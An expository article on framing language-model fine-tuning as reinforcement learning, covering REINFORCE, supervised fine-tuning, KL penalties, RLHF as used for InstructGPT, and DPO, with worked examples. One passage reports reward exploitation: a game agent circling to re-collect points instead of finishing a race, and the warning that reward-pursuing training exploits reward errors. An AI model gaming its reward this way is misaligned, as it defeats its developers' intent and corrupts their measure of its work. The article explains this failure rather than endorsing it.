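# Reinforcement Learning as a Description of Language Model Fine-Tuning and Self-Improvement

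## Language models in reinforcement learning terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes so as to earn higher scores. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model produces text by drawing tokens one after another from these probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a large amount of existing writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for some purpose, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. Much of this later training is called reinforcement learning. In their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) date its use on large models to 2022 and InstructGPT, a model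 that OpenAI trained on human preferences.

The term "reinforcement learning" now covers very different procedures. Some developers pay people to compare answers, others have a program check them, and others let the model write its own training data. Part of this work uses standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but part of it is ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce selected texts.

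Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two with a person looking for mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows how good the reception is at the current spot but not where to go next, so the person has to explore. In the supervised version of the task, someone gives the person a list of places with good reception. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody can provide the correct answers but someone can evaluate an attempt.

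### States, actions and rewards

The textbook theory describes a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step an agent finds itself in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each new state, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode:

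$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

Yang and colleagues map language models onto this scheme. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text. The reward is usually zero until the response is complete and receives a single score. The policy is the model itself, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

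This MDP is unusual because its transitions are known and deterministic. Each action appends a token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy, whereas a robot has to learn how the world responds to its movements. Nearly everyone also sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so the return at every token equals the final score. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 for a correct answer would be discounted to 0.37 at the first token of a 100-token response and to less than 0.01 at the first token of a 500-token one, which would implicitly favor short answers.

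The Markov condition holds because the state is the whole text so far. It fails when a conversation outgrows the model's context window and the software drops the oldest tokens, if those tokens still bear on the reward. Because the state includes every token, states rarely recur. Two responses to the same prompt share states only until their first differing token, so what the network learns in one state can help in another only if it generalises.

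A contextual bandit is the one-step case. The agent sees a context, chooses one action and receives one reward, and the choice has no influence on the next context. (A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine.) For a language model the context is the prompt and the action is the entire response. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on a training algorithm of that name, treats this response-level view and the token-level view as the two common formulations. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities,

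$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so the two views describe the same policy. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), a theoretical paper on preference training, switches between them by switching notation.

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for the token-level view because the bandit view ignores that the model writes token by token and allows only one reward per response. The product formula largely answers the first objection. The second matters when somebody can score individual tokens or steps, but matters little when only the finished answer is scored.

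In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent can't see the true state and has to act on observations that depend on it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), another survey, distinguishes preference training, which it treats as a single-step decision problem, from training an agent to act over many steps in a changing environment, which it treats as a POMDP.

Papers differ on what the policy in a POMDP depends on. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), it depends on the whole history of observations and actions. In the survey, it depends on the current observation. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), on training agents for long tasks, makes the action depend on the state itself, which is probably shorthand, since the agent cannot see the state. The history version is the one that fits a language model, whose input is the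 transcript.

### One exchange at three levels

Suppose a user asks a model to convert 50 degrees to Celsius. The model asks whether the user means Fahrenheit, the user confirms, and the model correctly answers 10 degrees. Each of the model's two messages is four tokens long, including the end-of-message marker, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

| | Token level | Response level | Turn level |
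|---|---|---|---|
| State | All the text so far | The conversation up to the user's confirmation | What the user wants, plus the transcript; the model's input is the transcript only |
| Action | One token | The whole final answer | One message |
| Number of actions | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Transition | Append the token; after an end marker, append the user's reply as well | None, the episode is over | The user reads the message and replies |
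| Reward | 1 at the eighth token | 1 for the answer | 1 after the second message |

The levels differ most in how they credit the clarifying question. At the turn level, the question has a return of 1 because the later reward counts towards it, so training can make such questions more frequent. At the response level, the question is part of the context and receives no reward. A developer could treat the first message as a separate bandit problem, but a grader who sees only that message may well give it 0 because it contains no answer.

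The token-level description also assigns credit to the question, but its transitions are no longer deterministic. After the fourth token a person replies, and that reply can't be predicted from the rule for appending tokens. Yang and colleagues' claim that the transitions are entirely deterministic holds only within a single message.

### The policy gradient

How does a score change a model? The quantity to raise is the expected reward. For one prompt $x$ it is

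$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

a sum over every possible response. Training needs the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest. The weights enter only through $\pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Nobody can add up a term for every possible text. Nor can one estimate the sum by averaging over samples from the model, because the terms do not carry the probabilities $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as factors. An identity from elementary calculus puts them there. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = (\nabla \pi)/\pi$, hence $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and

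$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This is now an average over the model's own outputs, which leads directly to REINFORCE, the algorithm Ronald Williams published in its standard form in 1992. REINFORCE samples a response, scores it, and moves the weights in the direction that makes the response more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. The formula doesn't differentiate the reward, so the reward can be something non-differentiable, such as a person's verdict or the result of a software test.

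The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. With a single final reward, each term gets the same weight, so treating each token as an action gives the same gradient as treating the whole response as one action. At the turn level, the probability of a conversation also includes the probabilities of the user's replies, but these do not depend on $\theta$. Their logarithms have zero gradient, so the trainer needs no model of the user.

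*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) divides by the length of the response in its language model version of the update, although this factor does not follow from its derivation. The division makes each token of a long response count for less, and the update is no longer exactly the gradient of expected reward.

In a toy example of the formula, a model has two possible answers to a prompt, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), and a single adjustable number $z$ sets its success rate $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 when $p = 0.2$. REINFORCE estimates this derivative by sampling answers. On average, the model gives the right answer one time in five, and the update is $1 \times (1-p) = 0.8$. The other four times, the reward is 0, so the update is 0. The average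 update is therefore $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, the same as the derivative.

Averages of this kind are noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each score. With a baseline of 0.2, a right answer has weight 0.8 and a wrong one has weight −0.2, so sampling a wrong answer now lowers its probability. The average update is still 0.16, but the variance of the updates drops from about 0.10 to about 0.06.

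### The same formula with someone else's text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of given target texts. For a dataset $D$ of prompts and written answers its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

SFT updates the model much as REINFORCE does, with two differences. SFT trains on text from the dataset, while REINFORCE trains on text that the model has just produced. SFT also gives every text a weight of 1, whatever its quality, while REINFORCE weights each text by its reward. In the toy case, SFT on the right answer moves $z$ by 0.8 at every step, compared with an average of 0.16 for REINFORCE, a ratio of $1/p = 5$. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the ratio would be 1,000, which is why a written answer is so useful on problems that the model almost never solves.

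Wang and colleagues use this likeness to put a large family of methods into one form, an average over some source of text of a weight times $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Filtered fine-tuning, which means sampling answers, keeping those that pass a check and running SFT on them, falls in between:

| Method | Who produced the text | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, or another model | 1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on one batch | A frozen earlier copy of the model | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
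| Filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples | The current model | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| REINFORCE | The current model | The reward |

If the reward is itself 1 or 0, the bottom two rows are the same method under two names.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes SFT itself as REINFORCE. In this version, the model samples its own responses and earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ when it reproduces the written answer, and nothing otherwise. In the toy case, the model earns a reward of 5 one time in five, and the average update is 0.8, which matches SFT. The paper concludes that training with both methods reduces to the reinforcement learning objective. The algebra is right, but the conclusion seems too strong. This "reward" depends on the model's own probabilities and shrinks as the model learns, so there is no fixed quantity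 whose expected value the training raises.

### Old data and the pull of the reference model

Text is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained produced it, and off-policy otherwise. Developers usually sample a large batch and then make several updates on it, so by the second update the data come from a slightly older model. Usage is looser than the definition, however, and Wang and colleagues still count such data as on-policy.

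Importance weights correct for the mismatch between the current model and the older copy that wrote the samples. Each sample gets the weight $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy. Suppose the older copy is right 10% of the time and the current model 20% of the time. About 10 of 100 answers from the older copy are right, so the unweighted average reward is about 0.1. Right answers have an average weight of $0.2/0.1 = 2$, so the weighted average is about $10 \times 2/100 = 0.2$, the current model's success rate.

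The correction cannot account for an answer that the old copy never produced. It can also let one sample outweigh all the others, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is only 10% more likely than before, the response gets a weight of nearly 14,000. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for preference training, uses a separate ratio for each token and stops adjusting a token's probability once its ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction that the update favours.

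The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, holds the model near a fixed point. That point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning began. The training goal becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where the sum is the KL divergence between the two models and $\beta$ sets its price. Let the reference model choose between answers A and B with equal probability, and let A earn 1 and B earn 0. A policy that picks A 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.37. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.037, hardly noticeable. At $\beta = 1$ it takes the total down to 0.53, and the best policy is one that picks A only 73% of the time, for a total of 0.62. An output that the reference model considers impossible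 would cost infinitely much. This guards against strings of nonsense that happen to score well.

### Three claims in one name

Calling a training method "reinforcement learning" can mean three things. The representation claim is that the method can be written as an MDP or a variant of one, such as a bandit or a POMDP. The objective claim is that the method trains the model to maximize expected reward, where the reward is not a function of the model's own weights. The objective may also include a separate KL penalty. The update claim is that the weights change as they would under a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as a policy gradient on the model's own samples.

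The representation claim holds for any model that writes text token by token, so it cannot be used to distinguish one training method from another. Such a model has states, actions and transitions of the kind described above, however it was trained. Barto and Dietterich point out that one can also always turn the loss of a supervised task into a reward, with smaller losses as larger rewards, though they remark that it is unclear why anyone would want to, since this only makes the problem harder. They find no general way to convert reinforcement learning tasks into supervised ones. For language models, a proof from the theory of preference training shows that every model is the optimal policy for some reward.

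The objective claim can fail, and one can test it by changing the reward and seeing whether the training changes. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on transcripts from its human support staff and also have a satisfaction score for each conversation. One can write this as an MDP with satisfaction as the reward. But if the company reversed every score, SFT on the same transcripts would produce the same model. The scores would matter only if someone had used them to choose the transcripts, and their effect would then depend on how they were used.

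The answer affects which failures to expect. A method that pursues a reward is likely to exploit the reward's mistakes. Yang and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which an agent that earned points for collecting items circled in one small area to collect the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. If a model only copies transcripts, the concern is what the transcripts contain.

The update claim is also separate. A developer who trains twenty models by SFT on different data mixtures and releases the one with the highest test score has selected for expected reward without any reinforcement learning updates. Conversely, when Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT update, it has the form of REINFORCE but there is no expected-reward objective. Some updates are close to a policy gradient without being one, such as those that divide by length or use old samples without importance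 weights.

Anyone who describes a training method in these terms has to specify six things:

- the state
- the action
- the transition from one state to the next
- the source of the reward
- the source of the data
- what one must assume for the description to hold

The assumptions are the easiest item to leave out. For the temperature exchange, the response-level description assumes that the clarifying question would have been asked anyway. The token-level description assumes that the whole conversation still fits in the context window. REINFORCE, at any level, assumes that the model generated the text with its current weights.

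## RLHF and DPO: learning from human comparisons

No program can check whether a summary is good, and hiring people to write better ones is expensive. Asking someone which of two summaries they prefer is much easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and many later papers use variations of the same method.

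### From rankings to a reward

About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these by SFT, using about 13,000 prompts. For a second dataset of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so there are far more comparisons than prompts.

The reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. It is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a complete response. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

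$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A response that scores 1 point more than its rival should be preferred 73% of the time, and one with a 2-point lead should be preferred 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This step is ordinary supervised learning. The comparisons could also come from an AI model, as in Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models, and the formulas would stay the same.

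The predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. OpenAI therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

In a test with five groups of labelers, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of a group whose data they had not, while the labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement between labelers is a modest standard, though, since they disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

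### PPO and the mismatch

In the last step, the language model answers 31,000 prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights. The objective is again expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, here the SFT model.

Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment. Their implementation nevertheless works on tokens. It charges the KL penalty at every token, and PPO also trains a value function, a second network that predicts from an unfinished text how much reward is still to come. The reward for each token is

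$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

with the score $r(x,y)$ added at the last one. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* calls this a contradiction: developers learn the reward as if for a bandit, and then optimise it token by token.

The two descriptions hardly contradict each other. The penalties on the tokens add up to the penalty on the whole response, so both have the same objective and, as before, the same plain policy gradient. The mismatch does matter for the parts of PPO that need tokens as actions. The value function has to make predictions from unfinished responses, but OpenAI initialised it from the reward model, which had only scored finished ones. If its predictions are poor, PPO credits the wrong tokens.

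The recipe still worked well. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training for the final models also included some ordinary pretraining text, because PPO alone had lowered scores on public benchmarks. The extra term for this text raises its likelihood, as SFT would, and involves no reward.

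### The policy that RLHF aims at

One can work out exactly which policy would maximise the RLHF objective. For a single prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The sum on the right looks like a KL divergence, except that the values $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total $Z$ repairs this and defines a new policy:

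$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives two possible responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the first response keeps its weight of 0.8, and the second gets $0.2 \times e = 0.54$. Dividing by the total of 1.34 gives the second response a probability of about 0.40. At $\beta = 0.5$, its weight is $0.2 \times e^2 = 1.48$ and its probability is about 0.65. Its probability is almost 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.22 at $\beta = 10$.

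Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. PPO can only move towards it.

### Is this Bayesian inference?

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. In the example, the odds of the second response start at 1 to 4, and the reward multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training by PPO is then a form of variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that one can't compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectories.

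Korbak and colleagues argue that "reinforcement learning" is the wrong description of RLHF. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, and it would make the model useless as a source of varied language. Other methods pull a model towards a target distribution without maximising any expected reward, and they get results comparable to RLHF's. On this argument, RLHF succeeds because of the divergence rather than the reward. One can fold the penalty into the reward and call the sum an expected reward, but Korbak and colleagues consider this "just a redescription", and the combined reward changes whenever the model's weights do.

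They are right about the combined reward, which is why the objective claim treats the KL penalty as a separate term. The rest of the argument seems less convincing. The penalty alone would return the reference model, and only the reward makes the target any different. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ comes from a neural network's score and a $\beta$ that the developer picked, so it isn't evidence in the usual sense. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer by 1 point, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of that answer are too high by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and applying Bayes' rule doesn't correct the error.

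The Bayesian reading is more useful for separating the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a model never to swear can define the target as the original model with all texts containing swearwords removed. Fine-tuning can approximate this target, but so can a program that discards any output with a swearword and samples again, which requires no training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in experiments, the expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

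### DPO: the reward model disappears

RLHF with PPO is cumbersome. It involves several large networks, and the model has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid most of this by reading the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Solved for the reward, it says

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

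The last term is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a formula for human choices that contains no reward model. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives every response an implicit score, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) compares these scores:

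$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the same loss used to train the reward model, except that the implicit score, computed from the language model itself, replaces the score from a separate network.

In the example with two responses, if people prefer the second 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1. At $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the difference between the two implicit scores is also 1. The second response then has odds of $e/4 = 0.68$ and a probability of 0.40, the same as in RLHF.

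If everyone prefers the second response, however, the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the probability of the first response approaches 0, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to the reference model. A reward model has a similar problem, since unanimous choices push the gap between its scores towards infinity.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

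### Which claims survive without sampling

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free". *OffSeeker* (2026), on training research agents, calls it "a widely used offline RL method" and uses it precisely to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. There, an SFT model generated several attempts at each task, the developers paired the two best with the two worst, and training then ran on about 21,000 such pairs without any further attempts. Whether this is reinforcement learning depends on the claim. The descriptions of the two methods differ in most of the six items:

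| | RLHF in InstructGPT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt; in PPO, also the text so far | The prompt |
| Action | A response for the reward model, a token for PPO | A response |
| Transition | Append the token | None |
| Source of the reward | A separate network, trained on rankings | The model's own probabilities, fitted to comparisons |
| Source of the data | Recent samples from the model | A fixed set of labelled pairs |
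| Main assumptions | Bradley–Terry choices; the reward model stays accurate as the outputs change | Bradley–Terry choices; the pairs cover what the model may come to write |

All three claims hold for RLHF. The reward model stays fixed while PPO runs, so training raises the expected value of a definite quantity, the reward model's score, though that score is only a stand-in for what people want. PPO is also a policy gradient method, and it uses nearly fresh samples.

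The representation claim holds for DPO, as it does for any language model, but the objective claim holds only in a weaker form. Reversing all the preferences would change the result, so DPO depends on the reward in a way that SFT on a fixed set of transcripts does not. But the loss measures how well the model predicts the preference labels, and training never computes the expected reward of the model's outputs. The two goals share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the network can represent $\pi^*$, and the comparisons cover all the relevant responses.

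The last condition is demanding. Suppose the example has a third response C, which the reference model produces 10% of the time and no comparison includes. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the other two responses' probabilities, so a model that produces C 90% of the time has the same loss as one that produces it 10% of the time, provided the ratio is the same. In RLHF at $\beta = 1$, the first model would incur a KL penalty of about 1.8, more than the reward gap between the other two responses.

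Something like this happens in practice. During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* explains why. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own outputs is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often make the reference model by SFT on the preferred responses, so those responses lose probability to texts outside the dataset.

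The update claim fails. The DPO gradient descends along

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO gradient raises the probability of the preferred response, lowers that of the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The gradient's terms look like those of REINFORCE, but the responses come from a dataset instead of being sampled from the model during training.

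The one exception is the first training step on pairs that the reference model generated. At that step the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every weight is ½, and the update is on average a REINFORCE update with a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, up to a constant factor. The resemblance fades from the second step on. Online DPO restores it by drawing new pairs from the current model during training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, accordingly places online preference methods between offline ones and full reinforcement learning.

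### Every language model is optimal for something

The derivation of DPO treats a response as a single action. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* repeats it for tokens. This requires a Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, which gives the total future value of choosing token $a$ after text $s$ if the policy is optimal from then on. The value $V^*(s)$ belongs to a text before the choice of the next token. With a KL penalty, the two obey the soft Bellman equation:

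$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the response is complete. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$. "Soft" means that $V^*$ blends the values of all tokens instead of taking only the best one.

As an example of the equation, suppose a response has two tokens. The reference model starts with A or B, each with a probability of 50%. Responses that start with B earn no reward. After A, the second token is C with a probability of 20%, for a reward of 1, or D with a probability of 80%, for a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, working backward from the last token, the value after A is $\log(0.8 + 0.2e) = 0.30$ and the value after B is 0. The optimal policy therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to 57%, although A itself earns no reward,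 and then picks C with a probability of 40%, as before. The formula for whole responses gives the same policy, so the mismatch in RLHF affects how PPO learns but not which policy is optimal.

One can compute the Q-function from the rewards by working back from the end of the text, and recover each reward from the Q-function by subtracting the other two terms on the right-hand side. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* proves that this map between rewards and Q-functions is one-to-one for token-by-token writing, where no state recurs. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every next token and turns these scores into probabilities by the same exponential formula that defines $\pi^*$. Its logits are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward.

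When rewards are assigned to whole responses, any model $\pi$ is the optimal policy for some reward. If the reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi$. For example, a model that answers every question with a recipe is optimal for a reward that favours recipes.

This is why the bare representation claim is so uninformative. A model can be optimal for some reward even if nobody trained it to pursue that reward. The reward is also not unique. Adding the same number to all the logits in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-function and hence the reward. Such changes are a case of reward shaping, which SCoRe uses on purpose. The claim is informative only if someone fixed the reward before training and independently of the model.

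Textbooks place the reward and the transitions outside the agent. In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out that a language model can be policy, simulator and reward function at once, with $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ as the reward for a token. Their training loss is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, although the model keeps sampling new responses for people to compare. The description is neat, but the reward changes with the weights, so it does not meet the objective claim.

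In a toy experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model gave two possible answers to a single prompt 77% and 23% of the time, while the population preferred the more common answer two to one. REINFORCE with a KL penalty made the minority answer rarer, and a stronger penalty only kept it near 23%. This follows from the formula for $\pi^*$. With a Bradley–Terry reward and $\beta = 1$, the odds of the majority answer rise from 3.3 to 6.7, which leaves 13% for the minority answer, and no value of $\beta$ can raise it to a third. DPO has the same optimum and so the same problem. The loss proposed by Xu and colleagues, which has no reference model, reached the two-to-one proportion.

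Token-level DPO also has a practical use, because $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single token shows how much credit that token gets. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* gives the example of a Reddit post about a job offer of $38,000. When the researchers changed a correct summary to say $250,000 and "management position", a DPO-trained model gave low scores to just those words, though it had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. The paper shows a handful of such examples and no systematic count.

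The theory depends on three assumptions:

- **Deterministic transitions.** Each token leads to exactly one next state. If a search engine adds text, as when developers train a model to use tools, the next value is an average over possible results and the terms no longer cancel.
- **Bradley–Terry preferences.** Every response has a score, and choices depend only on the difference. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.
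- **A shared starting state.** Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Otherwise $Z(x)$, or $V^*$ at the start, does not cancel.

### Why the detour through a reward model pays

RLHF usually outperforms DPO, even though DPO is simpler and the two methods have the same optimum in theory. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The result is puzzling because, by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its original source. A reward model therefore contains at most the information in the comparisons and the starting model, and text that the language model samples adds no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues also prove that RLHF produces the same policies as direct training on the comparisons if reward models and policies can express the same functions and the optimisation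 is exact.

They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with models from the Pythia family. Both arms of the experiment used the DPO loss and the same settings. In the offline arm, the model trained on human comparisons. In the online arm, it wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

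| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training won by 4.5 to 10 points. It also did better on the regularised likelihood of the human data, which makes it unlikely that the model was just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. However, to save computation, the researchers sampled only once, before the training round, so the data were strictly on-policy only at the first step. Since both arms used the DPO loss, the experiment measures the value of a reward model and of the model's own samples, but does not test the policy gradient.

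Swamy and colleagues went through five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Test or argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples are informative in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons | No new human judgments enter |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the model near the reference | Both arms had the same regulariser | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier, even if redundant | Nearly three times as many prompts | 56.1% to 56.6%, and 60.8% to 61.2% |
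| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Comparisons drawn only from the SFT model, with GPT-4o as labeler | Online training still raised DPO from 56.8% to 65.2% |
| Reward models generalise better to new text | Separate reward models against the one implicit in DPO | True, but this needs an explanation itself |

At the 1.4B size, the separate reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593 on held-out comparisons, while DPO's implicit reward model reached 0.526, even though both started from the same network and were trained on the same data.

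Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A separate reward model has to learn only the simple judgment, and reinforcement learning then computes the policy which that judgment implies. DPO has to learn the policy directly from the comparisons. In terms of the soft Bellman equation, its logits are a Q-function, which already contains the result of looking ahead to the end of the text. Rewards and Q-functions map one-to-one, but computing a Q-function from a reward is much harder than computing the reward from the Q-function. So learning a separate reward model makes better use of a limited set of comparisons, even though it adds no information.

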